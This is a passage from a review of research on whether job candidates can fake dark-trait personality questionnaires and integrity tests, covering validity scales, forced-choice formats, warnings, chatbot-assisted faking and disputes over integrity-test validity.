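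Evidence from higher-stakes settings mostly concerns malingering, or pretending to be mentally ill. Lowman (2021), in *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype-based informant ratings*, notes that psychopathic people may claim to be more willing to malinger and better at it. In one experiment that Ray and colleagues describe, people with high psychopathy scores were more willing to malinger and more confident that they would succeed, but they were no better at it. Ray and colleagues also cite a study of criminal defendants undergoing court-ordered assessment. Defendants whom clinicians rated as psychopathic scored higher on several measures of malingering. These defendants had a real incentive to malinger, and the researchers did not rely on them to admit their psychopathy. Exaggerating symptoms calls for quite different answers from exaggerating virtues in a job application, though a defendant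 who does one might also do the other.

### Whether they fake more successfully

Other researchers cite *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy* (Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson, 2015) as evidence that psychopathic people are unusually good at faking. The study tested whether jail detainees with moderate or high levels of psychopathy could make a good impression on three questionnaires: the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, the Levenson scale and the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. The detainees lowered their average scores below those of college students and people in the community. The more psychopathic detainees generally lowered their scores more.

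This is alarming for anyone who wants to screen with these questionnaires, but it doesn't show that more psychopathic detainees are better at faking, because people with higher initial scores have more room to lower them. A detainee who drops from 4.0 to 1.5 looks no more harmless than one who drops from 2.5 to 1.5. The study also compared detainees with moderate psychopathy to those with high psychopathy, so it can't show how either group would compare with ordinary people trying equally hard to fake. The college and community averages presumably came from people who were not faking.

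*Susceptibility of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP 4) to Response Distortion* (Knack, Blais and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter definition of success. Participants had to move their scores in the intended direction without being caught by a validity scale. The researchers tested 384 men from the community and 99 from a forensic outpatient programme before and after asking them to distort their answers. The men's initial psychopathy scores were unrelated to whether they succeeded.

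The two results are compatible. Kelsey and colleagues measured how far scores fell, which depends heavily on where they began, while Knack and colleagues measured whether people avoided detection. A highly psychopathic man can show a larger drop than a less psychopathic man and still have the same chance of passing undetected. The samples also differed, and Knack and colleagues measured psychopathy from the men's own initial answers, so a man who was already hiding his psychopathy at the first test would have been counted as having little of it.

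Whether candidates get away with faking matters more to employers than how far their scores drop. If psychopathic candidates are only average at faking, they can still beat a questionnaire that most people can fake well. The detainees did not need to fake better than others to score lower than students.

A smaller experiment in Croatia appears to support the idea of a special skill at faking. In *Psihopatija i uspješnost detekcije upravljanja dojmovima na upitnicima ličnosti* (a study of psychopathy and the detection of impression management), Vuković, Milas and colleagues had 107 people complete the Short Dark Triad honestly and then take a Big Five test and two validity scales. For this second part, one group answered honestly, one tried to look good and one tried to look bad. The researchers asked both faking groups not to be too obvious.

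On the Marlowe-Crowne validity scale, people trying to look good averaged 24.2 out of 33, compared with 17.7 in the honest group. Among those trying to look good, people higher in psychopathy scored lower, and Vuković and colleagues conclude that the scale is not sensitive enough to detect them. But people higher in psychopathy also scored lower in the honest group, which had no faking to detect. On the other validity scale, the relationship between psychopathy and scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. The simplest explanation, which Verschuere and colleagues proposed, is that psychopathic people claim fewer virtues to begin with.

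That starting point could still help them escape detection. The developers of the Marlowe-Crowne scale treat more than 20 virtuous answers as a sign of faking good. Suppose two applicants each add six virtuous answers when they fake. One who would honestly give 17 ends up at 23 and gets flagged, while one who would honestly give 12 ends up at 18 and passes. The second applicant is no better at faking and passes only because their honest score was lower.

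Research on how well people understand others gives another reason to doubt that psychopathy brings special skill at faking. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, intend or feel. In one common test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes each person's state of mind. People with more psychopathic traits did worse on such tasks on average, and the weakness was greater for the callous, manipulative side of psychopathy than for the impulsive, antisocial side.

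To fake well, candidates have to guess what an employer wants, so weaker mind-reading should make them worse at it. The effect may be slight on dark trait questionnaires, because it takes little insight to see that one should not agree with "Payback needs to be quick and nasty". Mind-reading probably matters more for questions whose best answer depends on the job. Song and colleagues did not study faking, but their finding has one advantage over most research on psychopathy and test-taking, because it held whether researchers measured psychopathy with questionnaires or with clinical checklists. It therefore can't easily be explained by better mind-readers hiding their psychopathy on a questionnaire.

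Much less is known about how well Machiavellians fake, because the experiments by Kelsey and colleagues and by Knack and colleagues covered only psychopathy. The best clue comes from Dinić and Bošković, who found that Machiavellians exaggerated their warmth less than others did when faking. Some Machiavellians were also cautious when threatened with random checks in the coin-flip experiment. Together, these findings suggest that Machiavellians might fake only as much as they need to. Moderate faking would be harder for a validity scale to detect, but nobody has shown that it helps Machiavellian candidates pass selection more often.

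### The people these studies may miss

Suppose researchers recruit 100 people, 20 of whom are psychopathic. Ten of the 20 admit it on a questionnaire. The other ten hide it, so they get low psychopathy scores and high faking-good scores. Nobody else fakes. The researchers see ten people with high psychopathy scores, none of whom seem to be faking, and 90 people with low psychopathy scores, ten of whom do seem to be faking.

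The correlation between the two sets of scores is −.11, the same as the average that Ray and colleagues found. But the correlation between being psychopathic and faking is .67, because every faker in the group is psychopathic. If the ten concealers had also avoided a high faking-good score, nothing in the data would identify them.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no "ground truth" against which to check people's answers, and that people with extremely high levels of psychopathy may be more prone to faking good than the overall correlation suggests. The other studies share this weakness to different degrees. Jones and Paulhus observed cheating directly but relied on participants to say how psychopathic or Machiavellian they were. Anyone who cheated and also denied having dark traits would have weakened the correlations, so the true link between these traits and dishonesty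 may be stronger than the reported figures.

Some evidence suggests that concealment on this scale is uncommon in research. Ray and colleagues cite a study in which people's ratings of their own psychopathy agreed considerably with ratings by people who knew them, which would be unlikely if most psychopathic participants were hiding their traits. If many people concealed their traits on questionnaires, clinicians' ratings should also predict behaviour better than questionnaires do. But Martin Sellbom, a researcher interviewed for Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Ask the Psychopathy Assessment Expert* (2021), said that the few good studies comparing the two directly show no clear difference.

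But people who have no reason to hide their traits in an anonymous study may well hide them from an employer. Even in research, questionnaires and clinicians often disagree about individuals. Among the offenders Watts and colleagues studied, total scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory correlated .42 with total ratings on the Psychopathy Checklist. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, about 36% of the people whom interviewers rated above average in psychopathy scored below average on the questionnaire. Some of them may have been concealing their psychopathy. Others may have had features the Checklist counts, such as a long criminal history, without the fearlessness that the questionnaire counts.

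Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying psychopathic people from interviews and official records instead of questionnaires. The study of malingering among criminal defendants did this by using clinicians' ratings of psychopathy. A person who denies being callous on a questionnaire can still receive a high rating on the Checklist, because the rater also has the files. The files matter because people may put on an act for the assessor too. Robinson and Rogers (2015), in *Empathy Faking in Psychopathic Offenders*, note that offenders with substantial psychopathic traits may want to hide their lack of empathy to avoid seeming cold-blooded towards their victims. Knack and colleagues asked the same people to answer honestly and then to fake, but this only partly solves the problem, because the "honest" answers may already be false.

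Using criminal records creates a different gap, because prisons and jails hold people whose deceptions eventually failed or who never tried very hard to avoid arrest. Watts and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to psychopathic people who have escaped the legal system or built careers in business, law enforcement or the military. Much of this work also lacks real incentives. *The vulnerability of self-report measures of psychopathy to positive impression management* (Kelsey, 2014) describes a related project as a simulation study, so those inmates presumably had nothing to gain from a good score.

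A stronger study would recruit people with no criminal record, assess their traits from colleagues' ratings and employment records, and then examine how they answer when a job they want depends on their answers. None of the studies described here did all of this.

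## Can better questionnaires prevent or detect faking?

Better questionnaires can reduce faking, but so far they have done little to make dark trait scores from motivated candidates more accurate. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) reviews the main remedies for personality tests in general. It concludes that tests keep some predictive value when people fake, and that many ways of preventing faking create practical or statistical problems. The most promising remedy is forced choice, which makes people choose between equally flattering or unflattering statements, but in the few experiments on dark traits it has not clearly worked better than an ordinary questionnaire.

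### Catching people who fake

The oldest remedy is the validity scale, which checks whether candidates claim too many unlikely virtues. Employers can reject candidates who do, treat their other scores with caution, or adjust those scores statistically. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, describes the drawbacks. Someone who agrees with "I have never stolen anything" may be telling the truth, and people who score high on these scales also tend to be more conscientious and agreeable. Adjusting scores usually doesn't improve predictions of job performance, and sometimes makes them worse.

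False alarms are a serious problem even for a fairly good scale. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants fake, and the scale flags 60% of the fakers and 10% of the honest applicants. It flags 180 fakers and 70 honest applicants, so 28% of the applicants it flags are honest.

Even a validity scale that detected faking perfectly would not show which candidates are dangerous, because most people who fake are ordinary. If 2% of the 1,000 applicants are psychopathic and all 20 of them fake, the other 280 of the 300 fakers are not psychopathic. And Knack and colleagues found that many people can lower their psychopathy scores without triggering a validity scale.

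According to Hogrefe, people with higher cognitive ability tend to overclaim more, so an employer who relied on the overclaiming test, with its invented items, could turn away able candidates. A high score may also reflect a narcissist's self-deception instead of faking.

Other methods look for signs of faking in the answers to ordinary questions. *A comparison of the response-pattern-based faking detection methods* (2025) covers three: checking whether someone's answers to unrelated questions are suspiciously similar in how well they reflect on that person, looking for particular answers that fakers give more often than honest people, and training software to recognise faking from examples of honest and faked tests.

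Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025), in *What if applicants fake their responses?*, tried to estimate how much each person was faking. Their statistical model treats each answer as a mixture of the person's real trait and a tendency to pick whatever looks best. They used a pilot study to estimate how faking affects each question. The model fitted the answers of 3,046 real job applicants better than one that ignored faking. It would probably work less well for dark traits, because a kind person who answers honestly and a callous person who fakes would both deny enjoying cruelty. The model could separate them only by their answers to other questions.

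### Warning candidates

Employers can also try to discourage faking by warning applicants that the test includes questions to detect it and that anyone caught will be disqualified. *Applicant Reactions to Warnings Against Faking* (2017) calls this an invalidation warning.

Moon and colleagues (2025) found that warnings reduce faking by a *d* of 0.31, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). That is useful for one paragraph of instructions, but small compared with the distortion in some high-stakes settings. If faking explained all of the 0.86 gap in honesty-humility that Anglim and colleagues found between applicants and non-applicants, a warning that removed 0.31 would leave nearly two-thirds of the gap. ITB Academic Tests adds that warnings may worry honest but self-critical candidates, and that employers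 cannot truthfully claim to detect all faking.

Warnings may also fail with people high in psychopathy, who matter most here. *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad* (Young, 2018) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which warnings had no effect on this group. Forced choice did reduce faking in that experiment. The warning result fits the coin-flip results of Jones and Paulhus, but two experiments are thin evidence that psychopathic people care less about getting caught.

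### How forced choice works

A forced-choice test presents statements together and asks people which is most like them. One pair in Young's test is:

- "Looking out for myself is my top priority" (psychopathy)
- "I am apt to show off if I get the chance" (narcissism)

A forced-choice questionnaire presents statements in pairs and makes the candidate pick one from each pair, whereas an ordinary questionnaire lets them disagree with both. Neither statement in a pair is obviously the better answer. To build the pairs, researchers ask judges to rate how desirable each statement sounds and then match statements with similar ratings.

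Scoring the answers is difficult. The simplest method gives a point to narcissism or psychopathy each time someone picks its statement. Suppose one candidate's true levels are 4.5 for narcissism and 4.0 for psychopathy, and another's are 2.0 and 1.5. Both are more narcissistic than psychopathic, so both may pick the narcissism statement every time and get the same scores. Everyone's points also add up to the same total. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a person's traits is strongest, but an employer needs to know whether that person has stronger dark traits than other candidates.

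Newer scoring methods use item response theory, which models how likely people at each trait level are to give each answer. In the method used for a US Air Force test of the dark tetrad, researchers first have a large group rate the statements one at a time. From these ratings they estimate the chance that someone at a given trait level would agree with each statement. If a person would agree with statement A with probability *a* and with statement B with probability *b*, the chance that they choose A over B is:

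*a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

If someone has a 60% chance of agreeing that they show off and a 30% chance of agreeing that they put themselves first, their chance of choosing the statement about showing off is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or 78%. A computer then searches for the trait levels that best explain all of a person's choices, assuming that most people are near the average.

A closely matched pair may still reveal little about how dark someone is. A milder person with a 20% chance of agreeing with the first statement and a 5% chance of agreeing with the second would choose the first, about showing off, 83% of the time, slightly more often than the darker person. To separate the two, a test also needs uneven pairs, such as a mild statement next to an extreme one. Young paired "Everybody likes to hear my stories" with "I hate being the center of attention", from opposite ends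 of narcissism. But Young points out that uneven pairs are easier to fake because they are hard to match for desirability. Test designers therefore have to give up some resistance to faking to learn more about how candidates compare with each other.

Forced-choice questionnaires have a good record on mainstream traits. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings. Scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher on average when the stakes were high, and in selection settings, scores on most traits rose much less than they do on ordinary questionnaires. Tests resisted faking best when the statements were well matched for desirability and the scoring allowed comparisons between people. Scores rose more on traits that were highly relevant to the job.

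The average of 0.06 probably makes the format look slightly more resistant to faking than it is. If a test's scores always add up to the same total, a rise on one trait forces a fall on another, so the average change is close to zero however much people fake.

### The US Air Force test

Drasgow and colleagues built the Air Force test in both formats, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Each version covers the dark tetrad and four favourable traits: achievement, even temper, selflessness and virtue. In the ordinary version, people rate 56 statements from 1 to 5. In the forced-choice version, they choose one statement from each of 56 pairs. The two statements are about different traits in 48 of the pairs and about the same trait in the other eight.

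The researchers tested both versions online. They asked 504 people to answer honestly and another 478 to imagine applying for their dream job and give whatever answers would help them get it. The table shows how much faking shifted scores and how reliable each version was when people answered honestly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between people rather than random error.

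| Trait | Change under faking, ordinary (*d*) | Change under faking, forced choice (*d*) | Reliability, ordinary | Reliability, forced choice | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.40 | −0.14 | .63 | .42 | .35 |
| Narcissism | +0.19 | +0.37 | .76 | .57 | .21 |
| Psychopathy | −0.16 | −0.02 | .68 | .43 | .44 |
| Sadism | −0.24 | +0.31 | .68 | .36 | .40 |

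Forced choice cut the fall in Machiavellianism scores by about two-thirds and almost eliminated the fall in psychopathy scores. But narcissism scores rose more than in the ordinary version, and sadism scores rose instead of falling. Regardless of direction, the average change was 0.25 in the ordinary version and 0.21 in the forced-choice version, so the overall distortion was nearly as large.

The rise in sadism scores is odd, since people would hardly expect cruelty to impress an employer. Some of the sadism statements may have been about violent films or sports, which the researchers included in their definition of the trait. People may have picked these because they seemed less bad than the other statement in the pair.

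The forced-choice scores were also much less reliable. For sadism, almost two-thirds of the differences between people's scores were random error. Low reliability can make a test look resistant to faking, because faking doesn't change the part of a score that is random.

Random error also limits how strongly the two versions can correlate. For psychopathy, reliabilities of .68 and .43 limit the correlation to about .54 (the square root of .68 × .43), so the observed .44 is respectable. For narcissism, the limit is about .66, but the versions correlated at only .21, which suggests they measured different things. Forced-choice narcissism correlated more strongly with agreeableness (.25) than with narcissism on the Dirty Dozen (.12), so an employer who used it to reject narcissists would turn away some of the more agreeable candidates.

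Drasgow and colleagues also asked people about their counterproductive work behaviour. The next table gives the correlations with each trait.

| Trait | Ordinary, honest | Ordinary, faking | Forced choice, honest | Forced choice, faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .32 | .28 | .09 | .09 |
| Narcissism | .12 | .16 | .03 | −.09 |
| Psychopathy | .22 | .22 | .18 | .13 |
| Sadism | .24 | .21 | .10 | .06 |

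For every trait, the ordinary version predicted misconduct better when people were faking than the forced-choice version did when they were honest. With a correlation of .28, about 59% of people with above-average Machiavellianism scores fall in the worse-behaved half, compared with about 53% with a correlation of .09. Together, the eight traits explained 9% of the differences in misconduct when measured with the ordinary version under faking, and 1% when measured with the forced-choice version.

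This comparison is somewhat unfair to forced choice. People rated their own misconduct on a scale much like the one in the ordinary version, so a tendency to give high or low ratings would affect both. Some of the people told to fake may also have kept faking when they answered the questions about their conduct. In the ordinary version, the correlation between Machiavellianism and moral disengagement (a readiness to excuse unethical acts) rose from .44 to .56 under faking, which would be strange if people had faked one questionnaire and answered the other honestly.

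Questions about charity avoid part of this problem because they ask whether people have done specific things, such as giving blood. When people answered honestly, the ordinary version explained 23% of the differences in charitable behaviour and the forced-choice version explained 20%. When people faked, these figures fell to 13% and 6%. The forced-choice version therefore lost more of its accuracy under faking, even though the format is meant to reduce the effect of faking.

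In this test, the forced-choice format made faking harder but measurement less accurate. The statements used may be partly responsible. The researchers had great difficulty estimating how people at different trait levels respond to them, and forced-choice scoring depends on those estimates. They also had to discard about 80% of the answers from their first online sample as careless.

### A second test of forced choice

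Young compared the formats in a stronger design, in which the same 705 working adults answered honestly and then as an ideal job applicant, with a $10 bonus for the best faked score. At least a week later, Young asked them about misconduct in their current job. *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* (Valone and Meade, 2024) appears to report the same experiment, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

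| Trait and format | Change under faking (*d*) | Correlation of honest and faked scores | Correlation with misconduct, honest | Correlation with misconduct, faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism, ordinary | +1.13 | .20 | .17 | −.02 |
| Narcissism, forced choice | +1.22 | .14 | .09 | −.07 |
| Machiavellianism, ordinary | −0.28 | .20 | .32 | .15 |
| Machiavellianism, forced choice | −0.36 | .26 | .20 | .16 |
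| Psychopathy, ordinary | −0.36 | .32 | .35 | .20 |
| Psychopathy, forced choice | −0.50 | .38 | .21 | .23 |

Forced choice did not reduce faking on any of the three traits. The table uses the more favourable of two scoring models that Young tried. Scoring the same choices with the other model produced a fall of 1.17 for psychopathy and 0.89 for Machiavellianism. An employer buying a forced-choice test would therefore need to know how the publisher scores it, as well as which statements it contains.

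Young's participants apparently saw narcissism as the least bad option. Ten pairs contained a narcissism statement and a statement from another trait, and in nine of them most fakers chose the narcissism statement. In the tenth, the narcissism statement was "I am an average person", which counts against narcissism, and almost two-thirds of participants instead chose the statement that it is wise to flatter important people. In eight of the ten pairs, choosing the narcissism statement also meant not admitting to psychopathy or Machiavellianism, which helps explain why scores on those two traits fell.

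The matching may have failed because Young's judges rated how desirable each statement is in general, while the participants were thinking about a job. Judges gave "People who are stupid enough to get ripped off usually deserve it" an average desirability of 1.17 out of 5, but Young suggests that someone imagining a sales job might see it differently. In *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response* (2021), Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues also note that desirability seems to depend on the job. So a test matched for one job may be easy to fake for another.

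When people faked, the forced-choice and ordinary psychopathy scales correlated about equally with misconduct, at .23 and .20. When people answered honestly, the ordinary scale's correlation was higher, at .35 compared with .21 for forced choice. Forced choice therefore held steadier under faking, but an employer who expects candidates to fake would gain little from choosing either format over the other, and one whose candidates are honest would do better with the ordinary scale.

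Honest and faked scores correlated at only .10 to .38 across both formats and both scoring models, so faked scores were a poor guide to how people had described themselves honestly. If faked scores predicted misconduct only through their correlation with honest scores, the ordinary psychopathy scale's validity under faking would have been about .11 (.35 × .32). It was .20, which suggests that the way people faked was itself related to misconduct. Perhaps people who misbehave at work think the ideal employee has more dark traits, though careless answering on both questionnaires could also explain this.

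However, Drasgow and colleagues report that Lingyue Li's undergraduate thesis found that a forced-choice dark triad test was substantially resistant to faking. The test included statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, so it didn't always force people to choose between dark traits.

In *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024) had 573 participants complete either an ordinary questionnaire or one in which they indicated how strongly they preferred one statement to another. Participants answered first honestly and then as applicants. Scores rose less in the comparison format, but honest and faked scores did not correlate more strongly than in the ordinary format, and in some conditions the correlation was negative. A smaller rise in average scores therefore doesn't show that faked scores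 reflect honest ones more closely. How far people shifted their answers on a pair depended almost entirely on the difference in desirability between its statements, so candidates can exploit even small differences.

### Making the statements less obvious

Neutral wording makes the desirable answer harder to see without changing the questionnaire's format. A test developer might replace "I am cruel to people" with "I say what I think, even if it upsets someone". ITB Academic Tests points out that neutral statements may no longer identify people at the extremes. For example, many people who are blunt but not cruel would agree with the second statement.

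The best support for subtler wording comes from the ordinary version of the Air Force test. Its psychopathy score fell by only 0.16 when people faked, compared with about 0.8 for the Dirty Dozen scale in Walker and MacCann's experiment. Drasgow and colleagues think people were unsure how an ideal applicant should respond to statements such as "I don't get emotional about anything". Although they specialise in forced choice, they suggest using the ordinary version for dark traits even when the stakes are high.

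However, the small change in the average understates how much people faked. When they faked, reliability in the ordinary version rose from .63–.76 to .87–.93. The researchers suggest that people answered according to their picture of an ideal employee instead of considering each statement carefully. Correlations between the Air Force scales and the matching Dirty Dozen scales dropped from .60–.66 to .43–.49. People seem to have pictured the ideal employee differently enough to change their ranking without changing the average much.

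Ambiguous statements could also penalise the wrong people, as on the Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory. A calm surgeon, for example, might truthfully say that they don't get emotional. The Air Force researchers did not test their wording on real job applicants.

### When a chatbot answers the questions

All of these remedies depend on candidates working out the answers themselves. A candidate taking a test at home can now paste the job advertisement and the questions into a chatbot and ask for the best responses. Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29% to 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for recruitment tests.

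Phillips and Robie (2023), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper. They gave each model two personality tests, one that people find easy to fake and one they find harder. GPT-4 did best, with a more desirable result than 99.6% of students on the easy test and 91.8% on the harder one. Most of the other models matched or beat people on the easy test but had more trouble with the harder one.

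According to Hogrefe, both this study and a follow-up found that forced choice was harder to fake for both people and models. The follow-up used pairs of full phrases, such as wanting better marks than other students and doing just enough work to get the marks one wants. The models were good at appearing conscientious but struggled to fake integrity, which is closer to the dark traits.

*Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller advantage. Each of its two experiments compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. One used an impression management scale to detect faking, and the other used an overclaiming test. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently outperform people. The researchers coached some participants and some ChatGPT runs by telling them that the test included a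 check for faking. Coaching barely changed impression management scores, but it reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming so much that, according to Hogrefe, the model no longer differed meaningfully from people who were faking.

These experiments used mainstream, job-relevant traits, and the 2023 models are far weaker than current ones. The models' difficulty with forced choice and integrity is therefore a poor guide to how well a candidate could cheat today.

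People who fake on their own usually still reveal something about themselves. In Young's experiment, for example, honest and faked scores were weakly correlated. But if a chatbot chooses every answer, the score depends on the model and the prompt and contains almost no information about the candidate. Suppose a test has a validity of .20 among people who answer for themselves and zero among the 30% of candidates who let a chatbot answer for them. Even if the chatbot's scores have the same average and spread as everyone else's, validity across the whole group falls to .14.

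Validity scales and overclaiming tests offer little protection, since a candidate can tell the chatbot to watch for them. Warnings might discourage some people from using a chatbot, but mainly those who worry about getting caught. Forced-choice questions may still be harder for a chatbot to fake, but they showed little accuracy in the dark trait experiments.

Employers can also look for signs of outside help, such as long pauses or switching between browser tabs. Hogrefe cautions that these signs are never proof, and that AI agents that complete a test on their own may leave different traces. A candidate could read the questions from a second device without leaving the test page.

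Phillips and Robie suggest time limits and browsers that block other programs. Supervised testing in a room without phones goes further, because it prevents candidates from consulting a chatbot during the test. They can still fake on their own, and they could practise with a chatbot beforehand.

Questions with checkable answers are harder to fake. Hogrefe gives the example of asking how many hours of overtime someone worked last month, instead of whether they take on extra work. A chatbot can suggest an impressive number, but that number can be checked against payroll records. This approach works better for conduct than for character, because an employer may be able to find out whether a candidate was disciplined for bullying, but no record will show whether they enjoyed it.

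## Do integrity tests still work when candidates want to pass?

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to predict theft and other misconduct before hiring. The tests keep some of their accuracy when real applicants take them, though researchers disagree about how much. But a good score is weak evidence that a patient, ambitious candidate is trustworthy, because most of the research covers ordinary staff and the tests barely measure the callousness, charm and calm that would help such a person.

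### Two kinds of test

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) distinguishes overt tests from personality-based ones. Overt tests measure attitudes to dishonesty directly, and some also ask about past wrongdoing. Personality-based tests predict misconduct from ordinary traits such as dependability.

The Stanton Survey, an overt test, has 83 questions about people's own dishonesty, their attitudes to theft and how common they think theft is. Paul Sackett, a psychologist who studies hiring, lists other topics in the slides *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, including how severely to punish theft, how easy theft is and what might excuse it. Two invented examples of overt questions are "What proportion of employees steal from work?" and "Should a manager sack a cashier who took $5 and later paid it back?"

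Dishonest people can fail an integrity test even while trying to pass, if they think dishonesty is normal. Suppose the test asks what percentage of employees steal. A thief who believes the figure is 60% might answer 40% to sound less cynical, and would still look worse than an honest applicant who believes it is 10% and says so. The question stops working once the thief realises what it is for and gives a low figure too.

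The Personnel Reaction Blank is a personality-based test. Candidates say whether they would like each of 30 jobs, then answer true or false to 60 statements that don't directly concern misconduct at work, such as "I often do things on impulse" (an invented example). Publishers say their personality-based tests measure various traits, from hostility to work ethic, but Ones and colleagues suspect that most measure conscientiousness. The purpose of these tests is less obvious, although most candidates could guess that an employer prefers reliable people to impulsive ones.

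### The dispute over validity

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones and colleagues, 1993) collected 665 correlations between integrity tests and work outcomes, and concluded that the tests predict both misconduct and job performance well. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test, and reached a less favourable conclusion. In the table, a higher correlation means better prediction.

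| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, all measures | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct, self-reported | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct, other sources | .32 | .11 (other people's reports), .15 (employee records) |
| Job performance | .34 | .15 |

These figures include statistical corrections, which can make a large difference. In one of Ones and colleagues' analyses, the observed correlation with job performance was .19. Correcting for inconsistency in the performance measures raises it to about .26. Correcting for range restriction (the people studied differed less from one another than applicants do) raises it further, to .31. Van Iddekinge and colleagues made only the first correction in their main results.

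*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers have often overcorrected for range restriction. It estimates the average validity of integrity tests for job performance at .31, compared with a widely cited earlier estimate of .41. It also estimates that validity falls below .05 in about one setting in ten, so an employer can't assume that a test will work as well as average.

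Both meta-analyses found much higher correlations when people reported their own misconduct. One likely reason is that a candid person admits more faults than a guarded one on both the test and the misconduct questionnaire. Among current employees, Ones and colleagues found a corrected correlation of .99 between overt tests and admitted misconduct, which would make the two measures almost interchangeable. Among applicants the correlation was .46, and the researchers suggest that applicants were hiding some of their misconduct.

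Records can instead understate a test's validity, because they leave out thieves who weren't caught. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees steal, and a test flags 40 of the thieves and 160 of the others. The correlation between being flagged and stealing is .17. If the employer catches only ten thieves, four of whom the test had flagged, the correlation between being flagged and getting caught is .05, even though the test is equally good at identifying thieves. Ones and colleagues therefore defend the use of admissions, noting that young offenders' admissions correlate at about .50 with their actual behaviour.

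The studies most relevant to hiring test applicants and later measure misconduct without relying on self-reports. From these studies, Ones and colleagues estimate a validity of .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based tests. A correlation of .39 implies that about 63% of people with below-average integrity scores fall in the worse-behaved half of the workforce. But these figures cover misconduct in general, including absence and rule-breaking. For theft alone, which overt tests were originally meant to predict, the estimate was only .13. Unreliable theft records probably don't explain this, since Ones and colleagues calculate that correcting for even very unreliable records would raise the estimate only to .20.

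Researchers also disagree about the role of the companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a corrected validity for job performance of .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by other researchers. Publishers have a financial reason to share their best results, but they might also run better studies. Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished results. This is only partly reassuring, because test publishers supplied much of the unpublished material, and any poor results they withheld would be missing from both groups.

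Ones and colleagues replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the new analysis used only part of the available data and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and those of other researchers does not prove bias. Harris, Jones and colleagues, a group that included test publishers, made similar objections in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012). They added that the analysis had given an incomplete account of how well the tests resist faking.

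In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues defended their results. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards. Some of the excluded studies compared integrity tests with polygraph results instead of conduct at work, and these gave validities as high as .80.

But stricter standards may not explain the disagreement. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two analyses on the studies most relevant to hiring. They concluded that the choice of studies, the statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely to account for the difference. Neither team had documented its data fully enough for anyone to find the cause. Until someone does, employers would be unwise to count on the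 higher estimates.

### Faking and coaching

Ones and colleagues argue that faking does not destroy the validity of integrity tests, because the applicants in their data had the usual reasons to fake and their scores still predicted conduct. The tests predicted job performance better among applicants (.40) than among employees (.29), but predicted misconduct less well among applicants (.44) than among employees (.54). The job performance result is surprising, since Loy and colleagues found that personality tests are less valid when the stakes are high. The applicant and employee studies also differed in design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faking.

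People can substantially raise their scores on both overt and personality-based integrity tests when instructed to fake, according to Sackett. Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell (1996) also tested coaching in *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking*. Every participant took one test of each type. One group simply took the tests, one tried to look good, and three were coached for the overt test, the personality-based test or both. Coached participants received simple rules for answering the questions and advice on how to avoid a suspicious validity scale score. The experiment gave strong evidence that coaching works on the overt test.

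Overt tests depend partly on dishonest people not realising how their opinions look. A candidate who has learned to say that theft is rare and deserves punishment no longer makes that mistake. Few applicants for a supermarket job would bother to prepare, so the tests could remain valid on average. A candidate for a powerful post has far more reason to prepare and could get such advice from a chatbot.

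### Tests disguised as logic problems

Conditional reasoning tests try to prevent faking by hiding what they measure. *Conditional Reasoning* (LeBreton, 2019) explains the theory behind them. People want to see their own behaviour as reasonable, so those with a strong desire to harm others develop habits of thought that justify doing so. For example, they may assume that other people are hostile or that retaliation is more sensible than forgiveness. Answers that fit these assumptions should therefore seem more logical to them.

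Sackett gives an example question about why American cars have become more reliable. One answer is that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars. The other is that, before foreign competition, they deliberately built bad cars to sell more repair parts. Both answers are plausible, but the second assumes malice, and choosing it counts towards a high aggression score.

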